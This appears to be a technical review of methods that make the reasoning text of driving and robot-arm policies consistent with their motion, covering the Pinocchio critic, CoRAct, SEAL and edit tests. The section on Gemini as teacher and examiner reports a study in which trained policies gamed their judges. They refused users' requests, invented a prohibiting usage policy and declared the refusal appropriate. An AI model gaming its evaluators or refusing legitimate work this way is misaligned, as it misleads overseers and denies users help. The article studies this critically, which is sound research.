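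The sideways error improved most reliably in scenes where the annotator preferred the new reasoning, but it also improved where the old reasoning was better and where both were wrong about the image. When the old and new reasoning were of similar quality, the error along the road improved by about the same amount whether or not they fit the scene. NVIDIA credits reinforcement learning with particular gains in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning quality, trajectory accuracy and alignment. The comparison supports the claim about trajectories better than the claim about reasoning.

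Foutter and colleagues call the coupling between text and driving "inconclusive", which seems right. A better path can still match unchanged text, since "slowing for the cyclist" fits many braking curves and one of them may be a metre closer to the human driver's. Scenes with wrong text and a better path are stronger evidence of weak coupling, because a policy that relied on its text should tend to drive worse when the text is wrong. But some of the six categories contain few of the 200 scenes, and the study mentions no second annotator for this part.

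Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) found similar faults in reasoning traces. In *Drive the Thoughts*, they labelled 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 and judged 50 of the traces unreliable, 43 of them because the image did not support a claim. Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these are not rates for ordinary driving.

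### Five checks on one trace

In their experiments, Foutter and colleagues used a planner that generates, in order, a description of the scene, a justification for the next manoeuvre, a pair of meta-actions for speed and steering, and a six-second path of 24 points.

Suppose the description is "a cyclist is ahead in the car's lane", the justification is "there is no room to pass, so the car should drop back", and the meta-actions are "yield" and "lane keeping". Pinocchio checks five pairs, and the table gives invented probabilities that each pair is consistent, for a path where the car keeps its speed and for one where it brakes.

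| Pair | Keeps speed | Log | Brakes | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Description and justification | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Justification and meta-actions | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Meta-actions and path | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Justification and path | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Sum | | −5.51 | | −0.31 |

The last pair is included because a path can match the meta-action without matching the justification. For example, if the justification calls for a full stop but the meta-action is only "yield", a path that slows slightly matches only the meta-action.

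With *P_e* for the critic's probability that pair *e* is consistent, the full reward is

r = −ADE + Σₑ log P_e + r_format

where r_format is 1 for output in the required structure and −10 otherwise. Adding logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of the product, so one bad pair can outweigh four good ones. The weights are equal, which means that a 2.7-fold fall in one probability costs as much as a metre of ADE. In the example, braking instead of keeping speed gains 5.2 points from the critic alone, as much as moving the path 5.2 metres closer to the human driver's.

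Foutter and colleagues derived this reward from the stricter goal of minimising ADE while keeping each pair's inconsistency below a fixed limit. The reward replaces the limits with fixed weights, so a more accurate path can still offset some inconsistency.

### What passing every check proves

Proposition 1 connects the checks to faithfulness. Let R(u, v) be 1 if *v* is consistent with *u* and 0 otherwise. With *z₁* for the description, *z₂* for the justification and *z₃* for the meta-actions,

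F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

so F is 1 only if all five pairs pass. The proposition concerns the strictest kind of faithful policy described earlier, in which each stage depends only on the one before it. Given a checker that makes no mistakes, the expected value of F for such a policy is 1.

The proof idea is that the policy produces each stage only from the previous one, so each stage's content must be traceable to its predecessor, and neighbouring pairs pass. The justification and the path are not neighbours, but they also pass because the path comes from the meta-actions, which come from the justification. All five scores are therefore one, so their product is one.

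Inferring "consistent with" from "produced from" requires the assumption that the policy uses words in their ordinary sense. A policy that brakes whenever it generates "accelerate", and for no other reason, acts strictly through its text but fails the check. For the non-neighbouring pair, the justification and the path, the meta-action must also carry everything in the justification that matters for the path. If the justification calls for a full stop but the meta-action is only "yield", a path computed from the meta-action alone may never stop. The proposition therefore holds for policies that meet both conditions.

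If the checker is perfect and those assumptions hold, a failed check shows that the path did not come strictly through the text, but a passed check does not prove that it did. Testing that requires editing the trace directly, as Manalu and colleagues did. Foutter and colleagues consider such edits impractical to optimise in training.

### Labelling and training the critic

The critic's training data consisted of 40,000 outputs, in four groups of 10,000:

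- traces that Google's Gemini model had written for recorded drives
- outputs of the planner after supervised fine-tuning
- traces with one part swapped in from a different drive
- traces into which Gemini had inserted a single contradiction, such as a justification for a different manoeuvre

Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every pair in every output as consistent or inconsistent, using the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a chart of the car's speed. To validate the labels, four people judged 100 of the traces. The table compares their judgments with Gemini's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column gives Pinocchio's accuracy against Gemini's labels on 250 withheld annotations, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases.

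| Pair | Gemini matched human majority | Kappa, human and human | Kappa, Gemini and human | Pinocchio's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 78 of 90 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.81 |
| Description and justification | 79 of 91 | 0.526 | 0.385 | 0.78 |
| Justification and meta-actions | 90 of 95 | 0.685 | 0.720 | 0.94 |
| Meta-actions and path | 83 of 94 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.88 |
| Justification and path | 83 of 94 | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.90 |

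On most pairs, Gemini agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The first column leaves out traces on which the four people split evenly, presumably the hardest ones. Pinocchio, a fine-tuned version of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, adds its own errors to Gemini's. If the two sets of errors were independent, Pinocchio would match the human majority on scene descriptions only about 73% of the time.

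A further problem with the second row is that, in the formal scheme, this pair tests whether the description supports the justification, but Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. A trace could describe an empty road, cite a cyclist in the image as the reason for braking, and still pass. When Gemini deliberately rewrote a description so that it no longer supported the justification, the label for this pair could still be "consistent", because neither the image nor the justification had changed. The critic's training labels therefore don't directly test whether the description supports the justification.

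The instructions also let vague text pass. A justification that makes no specific claim about the car's movement counts as consistent with any path. A description fails if it includes something that isn't there, but not if it leaves something out. NVIDIA's parser gives no reward for "the cyclist ahead calls for caution", but under these instructions the same words could pass even if the car keeps its speed. A policy could raise its score by making fewer specific claims, and Foutter and colleagues do not report whether the justifications became vaguer.

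The path is also difficult to check, because a car following a curve moves sideways much as it would in a lane change. Yu and colleagues had four models look for mismatches between text and path and scored them on F1, which combines the share of real mismatches found with the share of reported mismatches that were real. The models scored 0.56 to 0.62 with only the path's coordinates, and 0.65 to 0.82 when measurements relative to the lane were added. Gemini had to infer the lane from the camera image, although its instructions warned about curves.

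### Results for six planners

All the planners started from the same supervised checkpoint. Foutter and colleagues trained five of them further with GRPO, on about 100,000 American driving scenes for Pinocchio's planner, using these rewards:

- *Trajectory*: the negative of ADE.
- *Judge*: a grade from 0 to 5 for how well the output matches the reference, given by an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL model with a rubric from *Alpamayo-R1*.
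- *Confidence*: how much the trace raises the probability that the planner assigns to its own path.
- *Swap*: how much more probable the planner's path is after its own trace than after traces for other manoeuvres.
- *Pinocchio*: the reward with five checks, described above.

They tested the planners on about 20,000 scenes from Germany and 15,000 held-out scenes from the United States. "Consistent" is the share of outputs in which all five pairs passed Gemini's check.

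| Reward | ADE, Germany | Consistent, Germany | ADE, US | Consistent, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 6.117 m | 27.7% | 5.475 m | 31.8% |
| Trajectory | 4.169 m | 43.4% | 3.745 m | 47.4% |
| Judge | 4.282 m | 57.5% | 3.800 m | 62.4% |
| Confidence | 5.546 m | 25.0% | 5.316 m | 24.7% |
| Swap | 4.196 m | 43.9% | 3.734 m | 48.9% |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 m | 61.4% | 3.858 m | 64.8% |

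Pinocchio's planner had the highest consistency in both countries. Its ADE was higher than the trajectory-trained planner's by 3.7% in Germany and 3.0% in the United States, somewhat less than the "∼5%" that Foutter and colleagues state. Almost two in five of its outputs in Germany still failed at least one check.

The results for individual pairs in Germany show where the gains came from:

| Pair | Supervised only | Trajectory | Judge | Pinocchio |
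|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and meta-actions | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Meta-actions and path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |

The trajectory reward raised overall consistency by almost 16 points without scoring the text. The two pairs that include the path improved most, by 13.5 and 15.9 points, while the two that compare text with the image rose by about four points each. We would expect this pattern if more accurate paths came to match text that was already right, as in the earlier arithmetic example.

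The judge reward did better than Pinocchio on the pairs that involve the image. Foutter and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which is least accurate on those pairs. The judge also had the advantage of comparing the planner's description with a reference description instead of working from the image alone. Pinocchio's lead comes from the pairs that involve the path, which matter most for predicting what the car will do. But Gemini found a false claim in about three out of ten of Pinocchio's descriptions.

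The judge reproduces only the reasoning grade from NVIDIA's training. None of the planners was trained with the rule-based consistency reward, so the study does not show whether a learned critic works better than a fixed rule. A rule would take less compute and be less susceptible to persuasive wording. It could also check whether the meta-actions match the path, a comparison on which Pinocchio clearly outperformed the judge.

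The swap reward comes closest to rewarding causal dependence, since it compares the path's probability under different traces. In Germany, it raised consistency by only half a point more than the trajectory reward did. It may still have made the path more dependent on the trace, but Gemini's checks do not measure dependence, and Foutter and colleagues did not report an edit test on the trained planners.

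The confidence reward made consistency worse. One possible reason is that its formula multiplies the gain in log probability by 10 and passes the result through a function that levels off at 1. A gain of 0.3 already gives a reward of 0.995, so many outputs in a group may have had nearly the same reward, which would leave little training signal for GRPO.

The text may also have had little influence on the path to begin with. Wang's student project, *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, used the group's data and one of its supervised checkpoints to compare paths generated with and without reasoning. On the 336 scenes where both versions produced a complete path, the average errors were 6.840 and 6.841 metres. The reasoning made up about 5% of the model's context. Rewarding text for how much it reduced ADE produced about the same error as rewarding low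 ADE directly (6.10 metres against 6.08), although neither short training run changed the policy much.

Wang warns that the prompt without reasoning was unfamiliar to the model. The paths could also differ in individual scenes even though the average errors are equal. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that this family of planners is consistent because the motion follows the text.

All these tests were open-loop, so the car's movements never affected the scenes it faced next. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for tests in a closed-loop simulator. There, for example, a car that repeatedly brakes too late would soon face scenes that a recording of a careful driver does not contain.

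### Gemini as teacher and examiner

Gemini labelled the data used to train Pinocchio and also scored the final planners under the same protocol, so Pinocchio's reward approximates the evaluation metric. If Gemini tends to miss a certain kind of mismatch between reasoning and action, Pinocchio can learn to miss it too, the planner can learn to produce it, and the final score will not reflect it. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's errors pass into the reward, but they do not list the effect on the evaluation among their limitations.

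The closest experiment on this arrangement used language models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one large model to label training data for smaller judges, trained policies with rewards from those judges, and had the large model score the results. When the smaller judges graded without reasoning first, the policies' rewards kept rising during training, but the large model's scores eventually fell. When the judges reasoned first, the large model's scores became very high, but some policies achieved this by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

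Pinocchio gives its verdict without reasoning first, as did the judges whose policies came to score worse with the large model. Gemini's scores for the planner rose, so this failure had not appeared at the checkpoint that Foutter and colleagues tested. A driving trace also leaves less room to exploit the judge than an open-ended answer does, because the meta-actions come from a fixed list and the path is a set of numbers. But the descriptions and justifications are free text, and training did not penalise the planner for drifting away from the supervised planner's language.

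Gemini also wrote the reasoning that the supervised planner learned to imitate, and this third role probably helped the other planners as well. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that a judge often favours models trained on its own writing. They trained small models on text from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both large models compare the small models' answers. On average, each judge gave the model trained on its text a win rate 24% to 28% above the mean of the two judges' rates. The effect almost vanished with GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, so its size depends on the models involved.

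All six planners began with Gemini's style, so a bias of this kind would partly cancel out when comparing them. It might even favour the judge reward, which pushes the planner further towards Gemini's reference text. The reuse of labels favours Pinocchio, so the two biases may work against each other in the 3.9-point gap between the planners in Germany, but their sizes are unknown. The human check on 100 traces does not resolve this because it preceded reinforcement learning, so it included no text shaped by the critic. A much better test would be to have people or an unrelated model score a few hundred outputs from the final planners.

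### Adding hazards to real scenes

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations, so they also tested how the planners responded to sudden hazards. They had Gemini edit a hazard into each camera image from 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each planner's outputs for the original and edited images, without being told what the hazard was.

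An output could score 0, 1 or 2 for its text, its path, and the consistency of both with the hazard. Only a 2 counted as a success. The counts below are derived from the published percentages. Those for Alpamayo 1.5 fit 65 scenes instead of 66.

| Policy | Text responds | Path responds | Text and path consistent with hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 (18.2%) | 21 (31.8%) | 5 (7.6%) |
| Judge | 6 (9.1%) | 14 (21.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
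| Trajectory | 11 (16.7%) | 16 (24.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 (16.9%) | 10 (15.4%) | 3 (4.6%) |

The 1.6-fold improvement over a state-of-the-art policy reported in the abstract refers to the last column, where the difference is five scenes against three. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this favourable to Pinocchio would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The difference in path responses, 21 against 10, is less likely to be due to chance. However, Alpamayo 1.5 is a different model with different training. The trajectory-trained planner is the fairer comparison, and it responded in 16 scenes.

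In one scene, Gemini added a person in a high-visibility vest beside a stopped delivery truck. The text from both the Pinocchio planner and the trajectory-trained planner mentioned the person, but only the Pinocchio planner slowed down. The reward was meant to produce this behaviour, though a selected example cannot show how common it is.

Foutter and colleagues present the test as a direct test of causality. It does show whether a change in the scene changes the text and the path, but both can respond to the image separately. For Pinocchio's planner, the text responded in 12 scenes and the path in 21. If those responses had nothing to do with each other, they would coincide in about

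66 · (12/66) · (21/66) ≈ 3.8

scenes. The observed five is barely higher, and conspicuous hazards would push the number up even without a link, because they are easier for both the text and the path to respond to.

Pinocchio's path responded to the hazard in nine more scenes than its text did, so in at least nine scenes, someone relying on the text would have had no clear explanation of why the car changed course. Foutter and colleagues describe the low scores as a persistent challenge. They call the whole test a directional signal because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

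## Choosing whether training changes the text or the motion

Suppose a policy approaches a cyclist, generates "slowing for the cyclist" and keeps its speed. Training could remove the contradiction by making the car slow down or by changing the text to "keeping speed". A reward that only compares text with motion is 1 in both cases, although a passenger would want the car to slow down. Which change training produces depends on the policy's starting probabilities and on which parts of it the developer trains.

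### One advantage for both outputs

With r(z, a) for a consistency reward of 1 or 0, the average reward for one observation is

J = Σ_z Σ_a π(z | o) · π(a | z, o) · r(z, a)

Training moves the policy's weights along the gradient of J. Differentiating the product gives one term for each factor, and since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the result is again an average over samples:

∇J = E[ r(z, a) · (∇log π(z | o) + ∇log π(a | z, o)) ]

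Subtracting the group's average from r gives the advantage *A* and doesn't change the direction of the average gradient. The same *A* therefore multiplies both gradients, as it does with action rewards and in the joint update of *Alpamayo-R1*.

However, training can change the text and the motion by different amounts. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, with large groups, the shared advantage still credits each token, on average, for its own effect on the reward. Training changes an output most when the change would strongly affect agreement and the policy still assigns substantial probability to alternatives.

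### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers. Near the cyclist, a policy generates either "brake" or "keep speed". It generates "brake" with probability *p* = 0.5. The car brakes with probability *q₁* after "brake" and *q₀* after "keep speed", and both are 0.1, so the motion ignores the text. The probability of agreement is

p · q₁ + (1 − p) · (1 − q₀) = 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.5

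A network usually represents a two-way choice by its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The gradient of agreement with respect to each of the three log-odds is:

| Choice | Formula | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Generating "brake" | p(1 − p) · (q₁ + q₀ − 1) | −0.2 |
| Braking after "brake" | p · q₁(1 − q₁) | +0.045 |
| Braking after "keep speed" | −(1 − p) · q₀(1 − q₀) | −0.045 |

The gradient on the text is more than four times as large as either gradient on the motion, and it makes "brake" less likely. After ten steps that each add the gradient to the log-odds, the policy generates "brake" only 16% of the time. Agreement has risen from 50% to 81%, and the change in the text alone would have produced 27 of those 31 points. But the car now brakes 7% of the time instead of 10%, which makes it slightly more dangerous to the cyclist.

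Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5 here. This doubles all three gradients, so their proportions stay the same.

With other starting probabilities, the same reward has the opposite effect. If the policy generates "brake" 90% of the time and the car brakes half the time regardless of the text, the gradient for the text is zero and the gradient for braking after "brake" is +0.225, so training mostly teaches the car to brake. In both cases, the output that started closer to certain changes less, whether or not it was right.

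In the original example, adding a reward of 1 for braking does not stop training from making the text "brake" less likely. The reward doubles the gradient towards braking after "brake", but the text's gradient stays at −0.2 because the car brakes equally often after either statement. A reward for generating "brake" would have to exceed 0.8 to reverse the text's gradient.

In a real policy, the text and the motion share many weights, so they don't change independently as they do in this example. Blocking the action expert's gradient would not keep the text fixed, because the text's own term, A · ∇log π(z | o), reaches the language model without passing through the expert. To keep the text fixed, a developer has to leave that term out or freeze the language model.

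### Which output is more often wrong

Changing the motion to fit the text makes sense only if the text is usually right, and in vision-language models that answer questions about images, it often isn't. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four such models with GRPO to give correct answers, and had GPT-5 compare the reasoning with the answer in about 719,000 responses from different stages of training. When the two disagreed, the answer was correct more often than the reasoning's conclusion. Contradictions persisted throughout training and often became more common.

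Cao and colleagues then added a consistency reward from a small classifier, normalising it separately from the reward for correct answers so that neither would dominate. In their largest and newest model, contradictions on a set of visual puzzles fell from 16.3% to 3.4% of responses, while accuracy hardly changed, from 76.1% to 76.6%. This suggests that the reasoning mostly changed to match the answers, although the reward applied to both. On a mathematics test, however, their smallest model contradicted itself more often afterwards (54.8% against 47.0%), and its accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.7%.

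Sometimes it is better for a model's answer to contradict its reasoning. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) started models' reasoning with a false statement about the image and let them continue. The models that kept their accuracy best also contradicted their own reasoning most often. If they had followed the text, they would have answered wrongly. A consistency reward restored the match between reasoning and answers, but when Zhao and colleagues combined it with training on misleading captions and reasoning, training was unstable and risked settling on shortcuts.

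For robot arms, the motion is more often wrong than the text. *Do What You Say* reports that, on familiar tasks, a policy trained on the paper's smallest dataset wrote a correct plan every time, and most failures came from motion that did not follow the plan. For driving policies, either can be wrong. The path was wrong in Song and colleagues' test with mirrored priors, and the text was wrong in many of the Alpamayo outputs that Yu, Feng and Elbaum labelled.

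During training, the recorded drive can show whether the text or the motion is wrong, so separate rewards for correct text and correct motion can fix whichever is wrong. Even if this makes the two outputs agree, it does not make either depend on the other.

### Perfect agreement through a common cause

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) distinguishes several causal structures that could connect a language model's input, reasoning and answer. In a "causal chain", the input determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. In a "common cause" structure, the input produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. For a driving policy, the image is the common cause.

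Two hypothetical policies show why agreement between text and motion cannot distinguish these structures. The first computes its text from the image and, separately, its motion from the image. The second computes its motion only from its text. The numbers are probabilities.

| Policy and scene | Generates "brake" | Brakes after "brake" | Brakes after "keep speed" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
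| Common cause, cyclist ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common cause, empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal chain, cyclist ahead | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal chain, empty road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These two policies drive identically until someone replaces the text, like the two policies at the red light under joint supervision. Every gradient in the previous table is zero for both, so further training with the same reward would not turn one into the other.

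The reward does make the motion depend somewhat on the text while the policy still generates both statements. In the worked example, the gradients of +0.045 and −0.045 raise *q₁* and lower *q₀*, and after ten steps the car is 7 percentage points more likely to brake after "brake" than after "keep speed". However, the gradient for the car's response to a statement is proportional to how often the policy generates that statement in that scene. Once the policy always generates "brake" near a cyclist, training no longer affects what the car would do after "keep speed".

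*Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes reasoning as a post-hoc explanation when a common cause produces both the reasoning and the answer, and notes that the two can then disagree. According to *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, this disconnection between reasoning and answer is hard to recognise from the output until it causes a visible contradiction. A consistency reward trains those contradictions away, so it can remove the main sign of the disconnection without fixing it.

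NVIDIA researchers have built policies with this structure on purpose. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) trained two driving policies on the same 3.8 million events, each paired with a written explanation. Both policies learned to generate the text, but only one had an action expert that could use it. In a closed-loop simulator, the policy that could use the text scored 52.3%, and TacitVLA, which could not, scored 52.5%. A third policy, trained without explanations, scored 46.4%. Lu and colleagues point out that the policy generates its text from the same observation that the action expert receives, so using the text adds computation but no information.

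TacitVLA can drive without generating its explanation, which cuts the wait for each path from 269 to 127 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues suggest that it could still generate the text while the car follows the path, to make the system easier to interpret. The text might match the path closely, but editing it could not change the path. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often the text and path match.

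Text can still affect later motion in this design. On tasks that require memory, TacitVLA adds each completed subtask to a written record that it uses in later steps. It succeeded in 74.3% of trials on a task that involves counting button presses, compared with 7.7% for a policy with neither the record nor training on the text.

Developers can also directly reward a model's dependence on its reasoning. In their work on outcome rewards, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues cut a language model's reasoning short at each token and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. Training for correct answers alone lowered this measure on 19 of 40 tasks. Adding the measure to the reward increased the measure and preserved accuracy. Like PARC's loss, though, this approach rewards any change, including one in a direction the text does not state.

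### CoRAct changes only the motion

The contrastive method of Wulff and colleagues, described earlier, updates only the model that generates the text. *From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoRAct, a method for robot arms that instead updates only the part that generates the motion.

Its trace consists of numbers that specify how far the gripper should move and rotate, whether it should open or close, and where it should end up in the camera image (the waypoint). Software computes these labels from demonstrations. In the first stage, supervised training teaches one model to generate the trace, produce a chunk of eight actions, and predict the camera image that would follow those actions. The model cannot use the trace when predicting the image, because otherwise it could just place the gripper at the waypoint.

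The second stage freezes this entire model. The action expert's motion depends partly on its random starting numbers, so CoRAct trains a small network to choose better ones, given the observation and the trace. The idea comes from *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which treats the frozen policy as part of the environment and learns only what starting noise to give it. The small network can therefore select only motions that the frozen expert can already produce.

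For each example, the network samples eight starting points, the expert turns them into eight motions, and each motion receives the reward

R = −Σₖ λₖ · eₖ + λ_v · exp(−d / τ)

The errors *eₖ* measure how far the motion's translation, rotation and gripper command differ from those in the trace. To find *d*, the model predicts the image after the motion, a detector locates the gripper in it, and software measures the distance to the waypoint. The constants λ and τ set the weights and the scale. Suppose the trace describes a move of 3 centimetres to the left and the eight motions range from 2 to 4 centimetres. Training makes the starting points that lead to moves of about 3 centimetres more likely. Unlike PARC's loss, this reward specifies the direction and the distance.

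The update has no term for log π(z | o), so training cannot improve agreement by changing the text. In the worked example, only the two gradients for the motion would remain. With enough training, the car would brake after "brake" and keep its speed after "keep speed", so its motion would depend fully on the text.

CoRAct's incentive is weaker than that, because its second stage pairs each observation with a single labelled trace. The label describes the demonstrator's movement, so the movement reward also rewards imitating the demonstrator. A network could get the same reward by ignoring the trace and predicting this movement from the image, although reading the numbers from the trace is probably easier.

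### What CoRAct's rewards achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested each addition on two sets of simulated tasks:

| Training | VLABench | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 39.2% | 68.6% |
| Trace with movement | 44.3% | 72.9% |
| Trace with movement and waypoint | 47.5% | 73.5% |
| Same trace, movement reward | 49.3% | 74.6% |
| Same trace, movement and waypoint rewards | 51.8% | 75.5% |

About two thirds of the gain on each benchmark came from supervised training on the trace. The rewards added 4.3 points on VLABench and 2.0 on RoboCasa. With about 500 trials per benchmark, chance could produce differences of that size, although every step raised the score. The full method matched or beat four other policies in nine of ten tests, including most of those with unfamiliar objects, lighting or scenes.

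Agreement between the text and the motion improved much more than task success. The average gap between the stated and generated movement fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres, and the motion matched the stated gripper command 91.8% of the time, up from 69.8%. The distance between the waypoint and the gripper's predicted position fell from 6.0 to 0.5 pixels. Zhang and colleagues measured these on data held out from both stages, but the rewards optimise the same quantities. The waypoint measure also relies on the gripper's predicted position, which may differ from where the gripper ends up. Better imitation could explain some of the improvement too, because the labelled traces describe the demonstrations.

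A test with corrected traces is better evidence that the motion depends on the text. When the policy generated a wrong trace, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the movement in it, and CoRAct acted on the new version. On a flower-arranging task, corrections raised success from 24% to 52% without the alignment rewards and from 26% to 66% with them. On a task with chemistry tubes, corrections raised success from 22% to 40% without the rewards and from 30% to 52% with them. The gains without the rewards show that the frozen model already used its trace before the second stage. The gains were 12 and 4 percentage points larger after that stage, but two tasks are too few to establish that the rewards made the motion depend more on the text.

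On a physical robot, CoRAct succeeded in 56.6% of trials at tidying a table, 46.6% at spelling a word with letter blocks and 63.3% at picking named fruit. The best of the three other policies reached 40.0%, 33.3% and 56.6%. Each figure comes from 30 trials. The comparison did not include a version of CoRAct without the alignment rewards, so it cannot separate their effect from that of the trace and the architecture.

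The physical robot did not generate its trace as language either. To save time, it used two added networks to predict the joint movements and the waypoint, and fixed rules to assemble those numbers into a trace. An operator would learn little from a list of joint movements, though it may be excellent for controlling an arm.

Freezing the text also preserves its mistakes. The labelled traces used in training are correct by construction, but at run time the policy generates its own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these traces are unreliable after an error, because the policy has trained only on successful demonstrations. When a trace is wrong, an arm that follows it more closely will carry out the mistake more precisely. They also limit the method to statements that software can check against motion, and leave subgoals and long-term plans for future work. Given the trace "slowing for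 the cyclist", the method could enforce the slowing but could not check the claim about the cyclist.

### Selecting a motion without training

*Do What You Say* selects a motion that matches the text, without changing the text or the policy's weights. Its method, SEAL, works with a version of the robot policy π0 that generates a short plan, such as picking up the soup, and then acts until it generates the next one. After each new plan, SEAL samples ten action sequences and runs each in its own copy of the simulator. GPT-4o judges from images of the outcome whether the motion achieved the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

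Applied to the worked example, with a perfect verifier, this is surprisingly effective. If the car brakes in 10% of samples whatever the text, at least one of ten samples will brake with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The car would now brake 65% of the time after "brake" and almost never after "keep speed". Agreement would be about 83%, slightly more than after ten steps of the joint update, and the policy would generate "brake" as often as before. The policy itself would still ignore the text, and the motion would depend on the plan only because the verifier selects a different motion when the plan changes.

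The following success rates are for the policy trained on SEAL's largest dataset:

| Test | Policy alone | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Rephrased instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 81% | 91% |
| Added or replaced objects | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 38% | 53% |

Selecting among samples helps only if at least one of them is good. With the smallest training set, the policy completed 18% of the new combinations without SEAL and 16% with it.

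Choosing among ten sequences instead of checking one raised the average computing time per step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. Each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds, and SEAL partly hid this delay by running queries in the background. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover at least 70 metres before the first result arrived. CoRAct avoids these delays by doing its comparisons during training and sampling only one motion at run time.

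SEAL also needs an accurate prediction of what each motion will do. All its tests were in simulation, where copies of the simulator can predict the results almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that a physical robot could use a learned world model or a digital replica of its surroundings. Errors in either would add to those of the verifier, GPT-4o, which already had trouble judging whether the gripper was touching an object and was less accurate when objects blocked the view.

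The verifier checks whether the outcome matches the plan, but not whether the plan follows the user's instruction. If the plan names the wrong can, SEAL will select a motion that picks up the wrong can.

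## Testing a trained manipulation policy by editing its reasoning

Finding out whether a trained policy's motion depends on its reasoning text requires editing the text and checking whether the motion changes. Several groups have run such tests on DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm policy that Yin and colleagues trained with a task-success reward, and two of the groups seem to have reached opposite conclusions.

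### How an edit test works

The experimenter freezes the policy, lets it generate its reasoning trace, and replaces that trace before the policy computes its motion. A good edit changes one claim, such as "move left" to "move right", and calls for a motion the experimenter can predict. The experimenter keeps the images, the instruction and any random numbers used to generate the motion the same. Controlling randomness is easy with DeepThinkVLA because it always picks its most probable output. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) ran the same 200 episodes four times, and each episode had the same outcome every time.

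The test also needs controls. Reinserting the original trace shows whether insertion itself disturbs the policy. Inserting nonsense of the same length shows how much any unfamiliar text would change the motion, and removing the trace shows what the policy does from the images and instruction alone. The table gives invented results for three policies, in centimetres of movement to the right (negative numbers are to the left).

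| Inserted trace | Policy that follows the text | Policy that the text only disturbs | Policy that ignores the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "move left" | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| "Move right" | +2 | −1 | −3 |
| Nonsense | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| No text | −2 | −3 | −3 |

Compared with the original trace, "move right" shifts the first policy by 5 centimetres and the second by 2, both to the right. But nonsense shifts the second policy just as far. With *u* for the direction that the edited text calls for, a better measure is

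effect = u · [a(edited trace) − a(nonsense)]

This is 4 centimetres for the first policy and zero for the other two.

Many studies instead report task success over whole episodes, which is a coarser measure. The policy receives new images after every chunk of actions, so the arm can recover from a bad movement, and it can also fail for many reasons besides following the edited text. A null result is also ambiguous, because the instruction and images are still correct and the policy may get from them whatever the edit removed from the trace.

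### Swapping object names in the trace

Trinh and colleagues dealt with that ambiguity by editing the instruction as well. They replaced every object name in a text with another from a list of 29, so that "put the wine bottle on the rack" might become "put the caddy on the salad dressing". They tested four combinations on LIBERO-Goal, one of the four LIBERO suites, running 600 episodes for each.

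| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Correct | 59.3% |

In the second row, wrong names in the trace lower success by 20.8 points even when the instruction is right. This drop doesn't show that the arm reached for the wrong object, because any other failure would also lower success.

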